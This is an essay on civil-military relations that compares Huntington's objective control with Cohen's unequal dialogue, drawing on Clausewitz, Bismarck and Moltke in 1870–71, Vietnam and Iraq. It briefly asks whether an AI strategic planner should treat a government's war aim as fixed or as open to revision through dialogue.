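# Objective control and unequal dialogue: two models of how war aims are set, and which one an AI strategic planner should fit

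## What war aims are and why soldiers and politicians dispute them

Civil-military relations is the field of political science and history that studies how governments and their armed forces work together. One of its oldest questions is whether a government first decides what it wants from a war and then hands the task to its soldiers, or finds out what it wants by arguing with them over plans. Two American scholars gave the best-known modern answers. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should decide policy and leave the fighting to an autonomous military profession. In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen argued that statesmen should question their commanders throughout the war and keep the last word. Classics of Strategy's *Civil-Military Relations* quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, as saying "it's an Eliot Cohen world",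 and raises the question of whether she was recommending that world or only describing it.

The quarrel is a good deal older than either book, and it needs four terms.

A war aim is the political condition a government fights to bring about, as distinct from the military tasks that serve it. If a country has lost an island to its neighbour, its war aim might be that the neighbour recognises the old border and the islanders live under their old laws again. Capturing the island's port would be a military task, not a war aim, because the neighbour could lose the port and go on fighting for ten years. Strategy is the use of fighting to reach the aim. In this case, it might be to cut off the island's supplies until the neighbour would rather settle than let its garrison starve. An operation is a connected set of moves and battles within that strategy, such as closing the strait and landing troops.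 A course of action is one complete option for carrying out a mission, such as landing two brigades north of the port at night, or blockading the port and waiting for spring. A staff normally compares these options before the commander chooses one.

Suppose the staff then reports that the landing would leave four thousand dead and the blockade would take eight months. A government that had wanted the island back whatever the losses may find it would accept a demilitarised island under shared administration. Perhaps it has lost its nerve and should have known what it wanted before it began, or perhaps it could not have known until it heard these estimates.

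### Clausewitz on policy and war

Nearly everyone on both sides of the dispute starts from an argument by Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer. In the first chapter of *On War*, which his widow published in 1832, he describes war as force that one side uses to compel the other to do its will. Deciding what that will is and how much effort it deserves is a political matter, so war continues policy by other means. Policy continues to influence the war throughout the fighting, as far as the violence allows.

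Clausewitz returns to the point in Book 8, chapter 6B. In the older English translation that Bibliomania reproduces, he argues that the military view must give way to the political one because policy declared the war and is the intelligence behind it, while war is only the instrument. A cabinet therefore acts irrationally if it asks soldiers for a purely military opinion on what the cabinet should do. He thinks even less of theorists who want a general to draw up a purely military plan from a list of the available means. When people complain that politics has spoiled a campaign, he replies that their real complaint is with the policy, since a sound policy can only help the war.

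Clausewitz makes one exception, which gives soldiers their best grounds for objecting. Policy does harm when statesmen expect a military measure to have an effect it cannot have. He compares such a statesman to a man who speaks a foreign language badly and gives orders that do not match his intentions. Statesmen therefore need some knowledge of war. The chapter ends by saying that policy in war "takes up the sword in place of the pen" but still follows its own laws (Bibliomania text).

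Clausewitz concedes that political considerations do not determine where sentries are posted or patrols are sent, but he thinks they should influence the plan of the war, the plan of the campaign and often the plan of the battle. In *Political Control over the Use of Force* (Nielsen, 2001), Suzanne Nielsen, then a US Army major, points out that the case for political control rests on strategic effectiveness, not on democracy or anyone's rights. Clausewitz defines strategy as the use of engagements for the purpose of the war. That purpose is the peace the government wants, which need not be victory, so a general who wins a different peace has failed at strategy.

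Clausewitz does not clearly settle whether the aim or the plan comes first. *War Without Policy* (Pfitzner 2022), a study of the German army before 1914, quotes his warning that nobody in his senses starts a war without being clear about what he means to achieve by it and how he means to conduct it. This seems to put aims first, though it also requires clarity about the plan from the start. The opening chapter of *On War* adds that the political aim must adapt to the means, which can change it radically, but that it remains the first consideration. Clausewitz died before he could revise most of the book, and Nielsen cites Raymond Aron's caution that a prejudiced reader who selects quotations can find whatever he likes in it.

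Clausewitz recommended giving the commander-in-chief a seat in the cabinet so that the cabinet could share in the main points of the commander's activity. In the second German edition of *On War*, published in 1853, someone changed the sentence to say that the commander should sit in the cabinet so that he could share in its decisions. Generations of German officers read the altered version.

### Bismarck and Moltke outside Paris

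The most famous admirer of *On War* was Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff, the body of officers that planned Prussia's campaigns. After the defeat of France, he listed Clausewitz with Homer and the Bible among his greatest influences. According to *Clausewitz*, a volume in the Very Short Introduction series, Moltke probably had not studied the work deeply and took from it the ideas he already held. He did not accept that policy should come first even during a campaign, and this brought him into conflict with Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, in the winter of 1870.

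France declared war in July 1870, and by 20 August the German side was discussing terms. The *Diary of the Emperor Frederick*, kept by the Prussian crown prince, describes Moltke that day as determined to march on Paris and Bismarck as moderate and not very hopeful, and it lists Alsace among the conditions. Two weeks later the Germans captured Napoleon III at Sedan. His empire collapsed, but the new republican government refused to give up territory, so the German victory did not bring peace. From 19 September the German armies surrounded Paris, while the king, Bismarck and the General Staff all based themselves at Versailles.

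Bismarck wanted a quick treaty with a French government able to keep it, before Britain, Russia or Austria could intervene and bring the settlement before a European conference. He was also negotiating the constitution of the new German Empire in the same weeks. Moltke wanted to break French military power. By January he was telling the crown prince that after Paris fell, the armies should drive into the south of France until the country could no longer resist.

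Bismarck and Moltke first quarrelled openly over the shelling of Paris. At least through the autumn, Bismarck pressed for it because he was in a hurry, while Moltke held back because the siege artillery was short of ammunition and he expected hunger to force a surrender. The editors' introduction to Bismarck in *The Struggle for Civilian or Military Control of the War against France* describes him as less interested than Moltke in bombarding and starving the city, which reverses their positions on the shelling in that period. The batteries opened fire on 5 January, and Paris gave in about three weeks later, chiefly because it was running out of food. If this was a test of whether a civilian should second-guess a siege, Bismarck did not do very well. He had a good political reason for haste but may have expected more from artillery than it could do, which is the error Clausewitz allowed for.

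The other quarrel was over who could speak to the enemy, and Bismarck had a much stronger case there. In early December Moltke wrote to General Trochu, the governor of Paris and head of the French government, that the Germans had beaten the French army near Orléans. A soldier would see this as a message between commanders, but Bismarck considered it a political act and complained to King Wilhelm I. He argued that Paris would read any German approach as a sign that Germany needed a quick peace. He had expected to see the king before the letter was sent, and by the time he tried to stop it, it had reached the outposts. He asked the king to have him consulted whenever military talks touched on politics, and to let him question the General Staff directly about the military situation, but he did not ask to command anything.

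As doctrine, Moltke's reply deserves more respect than it usually gets. *The Science of War*, an American newspaper item, carried a loose translation of the central passage. Moltke grants that statesmen use war for political ends and raise or lower their demands depending on how it is going. The general therefore cannot know which demand he will end up serving, so he should pursue the greatest advantage he can get and let the statesman decide how to use it. Strategy serves political ends but is independent of politics in its means. In practice, this means statesmen have their say at the beginning and end of a war and withdraw while the fighting lasts.

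This argument is serious, and it assumes that war aims change. Where it fails, it fails because pursuing the greatest military advantage can rule out the peace a government wants. A march into southern France would have given the neutral powers months in which to act, and might have left no French government able to sign a peace. It would have ruled out the smaller peace that Bismarck wanted. Pfitzner argues more generally that an army that called itself apolitical planned every war for the highest political objective, and in effect denied the government the right to choose a lower one. Prussia had already faced this problem in 1866, when it did not want to defeat Austria totally.

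The king settled the matter on 25 January 1871, after Moltke and Bismarck had given him rival terms for the surrender of Paris. In two orders, he told Moltke not to send the French any letters on political questions until the king had decided whether Bismarck should see them first. He also told Moltke to keep Bismarck informed about coming operations and let him comment. Moltke protested but obeyed. Bismarck negotiated the armistice, which took effect on 28 January, and the drive to the south did not happen.

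Wilhelm had given Bismarck roughly what he had asked for in December, but had ruled only on procedure. Under the Prussian constitution, the army and the head of the government both answered to the monarch, and no office below him could coordinate the two. This arrangement lasted for decades. Pfitzner, citing the historian Gerhard Gross, writes that no chief of the General Staff shared his war plans with the war minister until 1912.

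Nübel (2025), in *Bismarck*, challenges the common reading of this dispute as one between a civilian and a soldier, because Bismarck held the rank of major general, took an active part in military matters and competed with the General Staff over both political and military decisions. The December letter served his own standing as well as the state's interest. Förster and Nagler (2013), in *The Prussian Triangle of Leadership in the Face of a People's War*, treat such conflicts as likely in any state, not just Prussia, that separates its civilian government from its military command, even in theory.

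Most later soldiers sided with Moltke, and some took his position further. Colmar von der Goltz, a widely read German writer on strategy, accepted that war serves policy, but only if statesman and commander agreed that the enemy's complete defeat always serves policy best. *Clausewitz* notes that this left statesmen little choice. In France, Jean Colin wrote in 1911 that once a government has decided on war, it must leave the general free to conduct it, though it may dismiss him if he does so feebly. Nielsen finds the same view in Douglas MacArthur's speech to Congress after President Truman removed him from command in Korea. By contrast, Nielsen sees civilian intervention in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US defence secretary kept asking the head of the navy for details of the blockade and the admiral resisted.

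### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists describe this situation as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and may want something slightly different from it. When the result is bad, the principal cannot easily tell whether the cause was bad luck, bad faith or a bad instruction.

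In most modern states the elected government is the principal and the general is the agent. At Versailles the king was the principal and had two agents. Each knew things the other did not and had a position to protect. On this reading, Bismarck's second request, to put questions to the General Staff, was an attempt to get the other agent's information. In the simplest principal-agent model, the principal already knows what he wants and worries only about whether he will get it. But in December 1870 Wilhelm had not decided how much of France he meant to defeat, and his two advisers were fighting partly over that question.

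Argument between statesmen and soldiers can correct the means, as when someone asks whether there is enough ammunition to shell a city. It can also change the aim, as when someone asks whether the war should go on after the city falls. Evidence that argument corrects the means does not show that it also changes the aim.

An AI strategic planner is an AI system that drafts, compares and revises plans for a campaign or a whole war, whether or not it is allowed to order their execution. It needs a standard of success to rank plans, so its builders must choose how it treats the government's stated aim. It can take the aim as complete, as AI planning tools now in use generally do, or treat it as something that its drafts and questions may help leaders settle.

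## Objective control: civilians decide the aim and the profession fights the war

King Wilhelm's orders of January 1871 obliged Moltke to keep Bismarck informed, but did not settle how much of a war soldiers should control. In 1957 Samuel Huntington tried to answer that question for the United States, which had mostly managed without an answer. For much of its history the country had kept its peacetime army weak, and its constitution divided authority over the forces between the president and Congress. Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, explains that Huntington thought this was no longer enough because the constant Soviet threat required a strong army, and he doubted that constitutional limits alone could control one.

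Huntington argues that two forces shape every army. A functional imperative comes from the threats it has to meet, and a societal imperative comes from the beliefs and institutions of the society around it. The two can conflict. In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), the political scientist Peter Feaver asked how a military can be strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

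### The officer as a professional

Huntington bases his solution on the claim that the modern officer belongs to a profession in the same sense as a physician or a lawyer, unlike a sculptor, a stenographer or an advertising copywriter. He makes this argument in the first chapter of *The Soldier and the State*, where he defines a profession by its expertise, responsibility and corporateness.

Expertise is specialised knowledge that takes long study and practice to acquire and provides standards for judging work anywhere. A good surgeon needs the same qualifications in Zurich as in New York, and Huntington thinks the same holds for officers in Russia and America. He describes the officer's expertise as "the management of violence", a phrase from the political scientist Harold Lasswell. Firing a rifle is a mechanical craft, but directing a rifle company takes a different kind of ability, and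 officers who can direct land, sea and air forces together are at the top of the profession. An army doctor has a rank but not this skill, so Huntington does not count him as a military professional. Huntington estimates that officers spend about a third of their professional lives in formal schooling.

Responsibility means that the professional owes society a service it cannot do without, which for the officer is military security. Huntington writes that a physician who uses his skill to do harm stops being a physician, while a research chemist who does so is still a research chemist.

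Corporateness is the members' sense of forming one body, with an organisation that sets standards and decides who belongs. Such a body has to stop its members from claiming authority outside their competence, as a general would if he claimed special standing on whether a province is worth a war. It also has to keep out laymen who claim competence because they have succeeded at something else, such as a senator who made his fortune in shipping and thinks this qualifies him to say how an army should cross a river. These two rules already contain most of objective control.

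### Autonomy in exchange for obedience

Huntington contrasts two ways of keeping an army obedient. Subjective control ties it to one civilian group, party or class, so that officers obey because they share that group's interests or fear its supervision. The Soviet Communist Party did this by posting political commissars beside commanders. This method gives only some civilians control, and the rest have good reason to fear the army.

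Objective control works by making soldiers more military and so, in Huntington's phrase, "the tool of the state". Civilians recognise the officer corps as an autonomous profession and let it run its own affairs. In return, officers stay out of politics and serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". Classics of Strategy describes this arrangement as a bargain.

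Huntington claimed that the bargain yields both safety and strength. He argued that officers promoted on professional merit owe nothing to any party, so no party can use them against another. This minimizes the army's power over all civilian groups at once. The same autonomy lets officers prepare for war by military standards. He thought their work makes them pessimistic about human nature, inclined to put the group before the individual, and deferential to authority, and that this outlook suits the work. Because he considered American civilians more hopeful, more individualist and more willing to question authority, he concluded that a government that made its officers think like civilians would lose some of its security.

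Much of the model depends on the claim that professional pride leads to obedience, and that claim is weak. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), the fullest recent critique, the political scientist Risa Brooks points out that Huntington partly measures professionalism by the absence of political behaviour, then credits professionalism with causing that absence. By that measure, a general who meddles in politics is not evidence against the theory, because his meddling counts as a lack of professionalism. Brooks also cites studies of Latin America and Asia in which professional armies entered politics to defend their autonomy, and Feaver's argument that professionalism did not stop American officers from shirking civilian wishes during the Cold War.

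### When the order is unwise

Huntington's advice to an officer who receives an order he thinks foolish depends on whether the order concerns policy or purely military matters. If a statesman chooses a policy that the officer expects to end badly, the officer should give his opinion and then make the best of it, because judging policy is the statesman's job. But if a statesman gives an order that is "militarily absurd" (a phrase from a passage that Brooks quotes), strictly military and without political implications, Huntington concludes that professional standards justify disobedience. His reason is that subordinates can presume a superior officer who gives a questionable order is militarily competent, but cannot presume this of a statesman.

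Huntington's officer may refuse a militarily unsound order only if there is no political reason for it. Suppose a minister orders a battalion to attack a hill in daylight, up its steepest face. If he gives the order because he once read about a famous charge, the officer may refuse. If he gives it because a night attack would pass through a village full of neutral foreigners, the reason is political, and the officer must obey even if he loses more men. The officer may not know the minister's reason, however.

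Atkinson thinks Huntington left out the most important orders, those from statesmen who abuse their office. Huntington's officers may not disobey for reasons of their own, but they have no professional duty to resist such orders, which to Atkinson sounds suspiciously like the defence offered at Nuremberg. Huntington does leave room for an officer's conscience when an order is immoral, but he treats it as belonging to the officer as a human being and not to the profession. Atkinson is therefore right that the profession itself has no duty to resist.

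### The case for the model

Feaver and Kohn (2021) do not accept all of Huntington's scheme, but their article *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, which the National Defense University gives to senior officers, states its democratic premise well. Civilians have the last word because voters choose and dismiss them, not because they are wiser, and so they have "a right to be wrong". That right is more valuable if voters can tell who was responsible for a lost war. When ministers decide policy and officers conduct operations, an inquiry can judge separately whether the aim was worth pursuing and whether the forces pursued it competently. The order and the plan are both on file, and the profession has standards for judging the plan. If a minister and a general have spent six months reworking the plan together, each can blame the other for the part that failed.

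The model also gives officers a reason to resist partisan capture that does not depend on what they think of the party. In a February 2017 speech at MacDill Air Force Base, President Trump referred to military votes for him and said "you like me, and I like you". That July he urged a military audience to lobby Congress for his legislation. An officer trained in Huntington's model knows that he should not take part. Brooks replies that the same training leaves the officer unsure what to do beyond keeping quiet, which the public may take for support.

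She also cites Heidi Urben's survey of more than 4,000 army officers. A quarter of them thought serving personnel could properly criticise elected officials in public, and a third wanted no limits on their public political expression. Brooks takes this as evidence that Huntington's norms are an inadequate check. His followers could read it as evidence that officers have not absorbed the norms, and the survey results are consistent with both readings. Brooks grants that the norms set a baseline of nonpartisanship and deference.

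Huntington also argues from expertise. He allows that an untrained civilian might do a junior officer's job briefly in an emergency, as an intelligent layman might help a patient until the doctor arrives. But he insists that only someone who works full time on modern war can become reasonably good at directing it. Bismarck's faith in the siege guns outside Paris is the sort of error he had in mind, and a minister who has never had to count shells is likely to repeat it.

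### Whether Huntington fixes the aims at the outset

In the popular summary of objective control, the government first states its goal, the soldiers then achieve it, and the politicians become involved again when the fighting is over. A journalist described this arrangement to Feaver and Kohn by saying that civilians name the destination "but leave the driving to us". Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the US Army War College, writes that the services teach officers to expect civilians to state the ends clearly, and to limit their own advice to ways, means and risk.

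Huntington gives the choice of ends to civilians, but he does not require them to make it once, before planning starts. He imagines an officer advising leaders who are weighing three policies. The officer cannot tell them which is most desirable, but he can tell them that their forces could easily carry out the first, that the second would be risky, and that the third is beyond their strength. Leaders who hear this may well drop the policy they preferred. Huntington's model allows them to change the aim in this way, in response to a soldier's advice about means.

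Brooks reads Huntington more strictly. She describes objective control as a linear system in which civilians settle their goals without considering the military means. She quotes a sentence from page 73 on how an officer should handle a decision with both military and political elements. Ideally, the officer works out his military solution first and then alters it as necessary on the advice of political advisers. This does not quite support her reading, because the sentence is about an officer's decision, not a government's, and the political advice comes after the military plan. It does show that Huntington wanted officers to keep politics out of their first draft, and she has good grounds to attack that restriction.

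The timetable is part of what Eliot Cohen calls the normal theory. Parker (2002), in *Fighting Men*, a review of Cohen's book, quotes Cohen's definition: civilian control works best when officers are kept apart from politics and have "as free a hand as possible" in their own work. Parker and John Plimpton, another reviewer of the book, both attribute the theory to Huntington. This is partly fair, because Huntington did want officers out of politics and civilians out of tactics. But unlike Moltke, he did not think that generals should control a war once it has started, though "as free a hand as possible" is easily read that way. NDU Press (2017) quotes him as writing that the justification for military force lies "in the political ends of the state", and a government can revise its ends in the middle of a war.

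Evidence that war aims change during the fighting therefore counts against the normal theory, but not against Huntington's as long as civilians made the changes. Anyone who cites him to support an AI planner that treats its stated aim as complete would be citing the popular version of his theory.

Many officers nonetheless learn that version. Feaver and Kohn report that American military schools still teach Huntington's argument as the "normal" theory, which leads attentive officers to think it is the approved one. The Cove's *The Soldier and the State*, an entry on an Australian Army reading list, describes Huntington as advocating "a stark division between politics and the military". A critic who wants to know how officers behave has reason to study the theory they learned, even where it differs from Huntington's book.

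### No clean line between political and military matters

The main theoretical objection is that nobody can draw the boundary that the division of labour needs. Clausewitz exempted little more than sentries and patrols from political influence. In Feaver and Kohn's summary of Huntington, the military decides issues that centre on weapons, operations and tactics, while civilians decide which weapons to buy. But the choice of weapons settles many of the tactics, so civilians also end up deciding matters assigned to the military.

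Morris Janowitz, a sociologist whose *The Professional Soldier* (1960) became the standard rival to Huntington's book, agreed that officers should avoid party politics but thought other political roles were unavoidable and sometimes proper. He wanted officers to be educated for those roles. Tony Ingesson, in *When the Military Profession Isn't*, doubts that "profession" is the right word, because an officer has to cope with shifting policy and an adversary he must defeat, and a surgeon rarely faces either.

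Brooks extends the objection to officers who believe in the boundary anyway. Her main example is President Obama's 2009 review of American strategy in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force there, pressed for more troops and a fully resourced counterinsurgency campaign. By the accounts Brooks relies on, military leaders underplayed the political limits on such a campaign and paid little attention to options that might have suited Obama's narrower goal of stopping foreign terrorists from attacking the United States. Ten years later McChrystal said that the war had been the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops for his operational objectives. This case is awkward for anyone who values the model for making responsibility clear. Brooks argues in *The Real Threat to Civilian Control of the Military* that the prevailing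 culture of professionalism absolves military leaders when the country fails to win.

Belief in the boundary also makes officers' advice worse. Brooks quotes General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that officers start from a clear objective, build a campaign to reach it, draw up courses of action at high, medium and low risk, and pick the middle one. He said the chance that an elected official will begin with a well-defined objective is "almost zero". Officials first ask what options they have, then work back to an objective. An officer who expects the objective first may take this for indecision or bad leadership, which Brooks thinks makes him slower to help. Janine Davidson, a scholar Brooks cites, found that the military often considers civilians' expectations of the planning process inappropriate or unrealistic.

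Brooks's survey evidence is harder to interpret. In the late 1990s, 28 percent of veterans who had served at high levels said that an officer could appropriately leave the service in protest at an "unwise" request from a senior civilian in the Defense Department. By 2013 the figure was 63 percent, and 23 percent thought an officer should resist such an order even at the risk of a court-martial. But the question did not distinguish a foolish policy from a militarily absurd order, and Huntington permits resistance only to the second. These veterans may include some who took his ethic too far and others who never learned it.

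Brooks's largest charge, made in her abstract, is that the norms she criticises help the military at the operational and tactical level but undermine American strategy. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) goes further and links Huntington's influence to the failure of American counterinsurgencies since 1957, though many other things could also have contributed over so long a period. Brooks's evidence about attitudes and advice is good, but it does not show how much a theory of professionalism contributed to the results in Afghanistan or Iraq.

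Huntington's defenders can concede that the boundary between political and military questions is blurred and still want officers to use it as a guide. For the government that has lost an island to its neighbour, whether to accept a demilitarised island is plainly a political question, and which beach to land on at which tide is mostly a military one. The length of the blockade is both. An officer who knows this can leave the first question to the government, expect a fairly free hand with the second, and raise the third with his minister before acting. The Ashbrook Center (2007) similarly holds that the book's civil-military distinction, military subordination and the importance of professionalism do not depend on the flawed parts of the model. *Saving Samuel Huntington and the Need for Pragmatic Civil–Military Relations* keeps objective control for certain conditions and operations.

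Feaver and Kohn let civilians rule on the cases in the middle, so civilians draw the line between political and military decisions and may move it. This is workable, but it changes Huntington's bargain, because officers must obey whether or not they are given autonomy, and civilians can withdraw that autonomy. Only prudence would restrain civilians, and one reason for restraint is that officers who are overruled on every detail may stop offering their best judgment.

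Huntington's permission to disobey applies only when an order is completely removed from politics. If Brooks is right about how far politics reaches into military affairs, very few orders meet that condition. An officer who accepts her argument can hardly ever claim the permission, so the officers likely to claim it are those who still see a sharp line between politics and military affairs.

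## Unequal dialogue: civilians question the plans and keep the last word

Huntington's division of labour depends on a military sphere that politics does not reach. Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University who had also worked in the Pentagon, denies that any such sphere exists. If any military decision can turn out to have a political side, civilian leaders may question any of them, and how far they go depends on their judgment of the case. But according to an essay on Cohen's book in the Claremont Review of Books, he thinks a politician who tries to dictate military action is almost always foolish.

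In *Supreme Command*, Cohen (2003) explains the normal theory by comparing the statesman to a patient who urgently needs surgery. The patient may refuse the operation, choose his surgeon and perhaps choose between two procedures, but he should not pick the scalpel. On this view, a statesman is meddling if he asks too many questions about tactics, equipment, campaign design or how officers measure success. Cohen argues that Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion won because they meddled in this way.

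Generals complained about such people long before Lincoln. In 168 BC, before leaving for a war in Macedonia, the Roman consul Lucius Aemilius told his fellow citizens that anyone with advice for him could come along, and offered to supply a horse and a tent. He told everyone else to find something in the city to talk about. Cohen, citing the historian Livy, adds that an unusually large number of senators went with him.

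### Why it is a dialogue and why it is unequal

In the book's definition, which Parker quotes, the exchange is a dialogue because both sides give their views bluntly, sometimes offensively, and "not once but repeatedly". It is unequal because nobody questions the civilian's final authority. Cohen's model differs from Moltke's and from the normal theory because the exchange continues throughout the fighting.

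In Cohen's account of unequal dialogue, statesmen nagged and bullied their commanders but seldom overruled them. They expected open disagreement in the council chamber and obedience outside it. Cohen told PBS NewsHour in 2002 about a head of the Royal Air Force who caught himself yelling at Churchill and apologised. Churchill glared at him and replied that in war you did not have to be nice, only right.

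### How a statesman questions a plan

Churchill's maxim was "It is always right to probe". To follow it, a statesman must first learn enough about ships, shells and fuel to notice a weak answer, but he doesn't need to know enough to do the general's job.

A civilian leader can look for the assumptions in a military plan. In January 1941 Britain was expecting a German invasion in the spring, and in a British exercise the invaders had done very well. As Cohen described it to PBS NewsHour, Churchill asked how many ships and aircraft the exercise had given the Germans, what losses it had assumed and where the Germans had got their fuel. The war cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home. If the exercise had overstated German strength, Britain could spare more of the tanks.

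A statesman also needs alternatives, because if his staff brings him only one plan, he can do little but accept it. He has to make officers who disagree argue in front of him, and he may have to look for dissenters outside the government. In the National Defense University reader, Feaver and Kohn explain why officers and civilians clash over alternatives. Recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs have said they provide "best military advice", and to a civilian the word "best" implies that there is only one answer. It can even sound like a threat, because advice he rejects may leak and be used to criticize him. Feaver and Kohn ask which advice was best in 2006, when some distinguished officers urged President Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others urged him not to.

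The answers then need checking against other evidence. Cohen's main example of leaders failing to do this is the Vietnam War, which American officers often cite as proof that politicians should keep out. President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, picked bombing targets in North Vietnam, but according to the Claremont Review of Books essay, Cohen faults them for looking at the wrong details. They did not compare the army's strategy of attrition in the South with events in the field, or make its planners defend it against professionals who disagreed. In Cohen's account, General William Westmoreland had a free hand on the ground. A Hoover Institution summary that presents Vietnam as a war in which soldiers simply carried out a civilian strategy therefore describes the bombing fairly well, but not the ground war.

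Westmoreland also kept his command for four years, and Cohen told PBS NewsHour that Lincoln would never have let that happen. Peacetime armies promote some officers who prove too narrow, indecisive or unlucky for high command in war. A statesman can't judge from results alone whom to dismiss, because the outcome of a battle may not reflect the general's ability. He has to hear his generals defend their plans under questioning, which tests the generals as well as the plans. He then decides, and often leaves the general's plan unchanged.

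### The case against a division of labour

Cohen's most general reason for civilians to question military plans is Clausewitz's point that political considerations can affect any military action, however small. One example is a proposal to raise the speed of Atlantic convoys by two knots. The ships in a faster convoy would be safer, but more of the slow ships would have to sail outside it at greater risk. Britain depended on those cargoes to survive, so Churchill had to decide how much risk to accept and for which ships. Nobody listing political matters in advance would have thought to include convoy speed.

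A second reason is that military experts disagree. The Royal Air Force had a way of deceiving German radar, then code-named Window and now known as chaff. Its bomber commanders wanted to use it because it would save their crews. The officers responsible for defending Britain objected that the Germans would learn the trick and use it over British cities. Cohen told PBS NewsHour that the question had no right answer, and it went up to Churchill because the air force could not settle it. Officers of the same service, who presumably shared the professional standards that Huntington relied on, had reached opposite conclusions. A stronger air force chief could have imposed a decision, as a follower of Huntington could reply, but he would have been choosing between the lives of bomber crews and the lives of Londoners, which is hardly a technical matter.

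Even a very good commander sees a war from the perspective of the particular operations he or she is responsible for. Cohen expects the statesman to see more of the whole and to know when a political need should override even a pressing military one.

In a separate review in the Claremont Review of Books, a critic asks why anyone should write about the relations between civilians and soldiers if only prudence separates political from military judgment, instead of asking who was right in each case and why. That is a good question for a historian, but a prime minister has to choose before anyone knows who is right, and he needs a way to find out which of his advisers has thought the matter through. The objection does limit what Cohen can claim, however, because a statesman may question his generals thoroughly and still prefer the wrong one.

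### Better means or different aims

Cohen's argument makes a weak claim that civilians' questions improve the means of a war. It also makes a strong claim that these questions change the war's aims, or supply them where the government had not worked them out.

Cohen asserts the weak claim directly, telling PBS NewsHour that there was "no question" a political leader can make his general a better one. Most of his examples concern means. Churchill's questions about the exercise were about where to send tanks, and the dispute over Window was about how to bomb Germany. Neither made Britain reconsider what it was fighting for. The Vietnam example is much the same, since Cohen wanted Johnson to test a strategy. He takes no position on whether better questions would have won that war.

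Cohen gives weaker support for the strong claim. He praises Lincoln for asking "What are we trying to do?", but a president who knows his aim might ask that to find out whether his general does. Cohen offers better support in his first chapter, where he contrasts soldiers with doctors and lawyers, who usually know what would count as success. He observes that political objectives in war are often ambiguous or contradictory, and that statesmen have trouble spelling them out in advance. This gives a government a reason to keep discussing its aims, but it doesn't show that arguing over plans settles them.

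Cohen thinks that soldiers had the decisive say in when the fighting stopped in the 1991 Gulf War, and that politicians should have been more involved in negotiating the armistice. When a government stops fighting affects what it gets from the war, so leaders who ask no questions may let their generals decide part of the war's aim. It is unclear whether asking more questions would have led the first President Bush to a different aim.

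In Cohen's account of the planning for the 2003 Iraq war, policy mostly shaped the military plan, rather than the reverse. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted a small force that could deploy quickly, partly because the United States had not formally committed to war and a huge build-up would have been hard to reverse. He wanted a plan that would leave the president a choice, whereas Moltke's proposed march into southern France would have taken choice away from King Wilhelm.

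An AI planner that took its aim as given could still answer every question Churchill asked about the exercise and offer several courses of action. The weak claim is therefore no reason to prefer either a fixed-aim planner or a dialogue planner. Only the strong claim would favour the dialogue planner, and Cohen does little to establish it.

### What the model asks of both sides

The statesman has to give the war a lot of time and put up with people who tell him he is wrong. PBS NewsHour asked Cohen what happens to a country whose leader lacks the gifts of a Lincoln or a Churchill. He answered that the basic ideas still apply, because Lincoln was impressive for his relentless common sense. Lincoln's military service consisted of about a month in an Indian campaign, and he saw no combat.

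This somewhat understates the skill a leader needs. Cohen also says he believes in great statesmen, whose skill exceeds that of ordinary politicians, and he built his book around four of them. Common sense may be enough to ask where the enemy's fuel comes from, but a leader also has to recognise a bad answer when an experienced general gives it confidently.

Officers have to speak frankly and then obey. Parker notes that commanders who loathed their civilian masters still had to justify their advice to them. In a 2010 interview with The American Interest, Cohen said that officers should be politically literate without becoming politicised, and that civilians should neither mistrust and manipulate the military nor idealise it. He distrusts too much harmony between the two. Westmoreland called Johnson the most thoughtful and considerate man he had ever known, and Cohen takes this as a sign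 that something was wrong between them.

Officers may want a clear objective early, but civilians, as Feaver and Kohn note in the National Defense University reader, put off decisions to preserve the president's options. Cohen's model does not remove this conflict and may make it worse, because the plan can still change while civilians are questioning it.

### What Cohen has said since 2002

President George W. Bush told a journalist in the summer of 2002 that he had *Supreme Command* on his holiday reading list. Many people assumed he took it as permission to ignore hesitant generals before invading Iraq. Cohen favoured the invasion, but he later wrote that the book had not argued for it.

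The September 2003 paperback added an afterword, "Rumsfeld's War". In it, according to the Claremont Review of Books essay, Cohen extended his model from heads of government to defence ministers and argued that the planning for Iraq had followed it. Rumsfeld had pushed General Tommy Franks, the theatre commander, towards a ground force about two-fifths the size of the one used in 1991. Cohen credited the resulting plan with "a swift and relatively cheap victory on the battlefield", but noted that American forces had seemed unprepared for the collapse of order afterwards and that the long-term outcome was still unclear.

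Two years later, when his eldest son was about to deploy to Iraq as an army officer, Cohen wrote in the *Washington Post* that he still found the basic rationale for the war sound. But he had not imagined that the civilian and military high command would treat the period after the invasion as secondary. He also had not expected the two Americans in charge early in the occupation, Ambassador Paul Bremer and General Ricardo Sanchez, to be so unsuited to their tasks and still serve their full terms, though he wrote that he "might have guessed" all of this.

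Cohen's defenders can say that the dialogue was incomplete because Rumsfeld asked hard questions about the invasion but too few about the occupation. They may well be right, but if every failure counts as a missing question, the theory becomes as hard to refute as Huntington's claim about professionalism. Iraq is a better test than most because Cohen said that the planning followed his model before he knew how the occupation would go. The case suggests that a civilian can probe relentlessly without questioning the most important assumption. Nobody has time to ask about everything, and the model offers no guidance on which assumptions to question.

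The Claremont Review of Books essay finds better support for Cohen in the surge of 2007, when Bush sent more troops to Iraq and changed how they fought. He acted on the advice of some civilians and some current and former officers, against much opposition in the Pentagon and the theatre command. Cohen joined the State Department that year and helped change the policy.

In 2010 President Obama dismissed General McChrystal from command in Afghanistan after a magazine reported disparaging remarks by the general and his staff. Cohen admired McChrystal but told The American Interest that he had to go. He was more critical of Obama's December 2009 announcement of a July 2011 deadline for withdrawal. He thought that one sentence had led Afghan and Pakistani leaders to act as though the Americans were already leaving.

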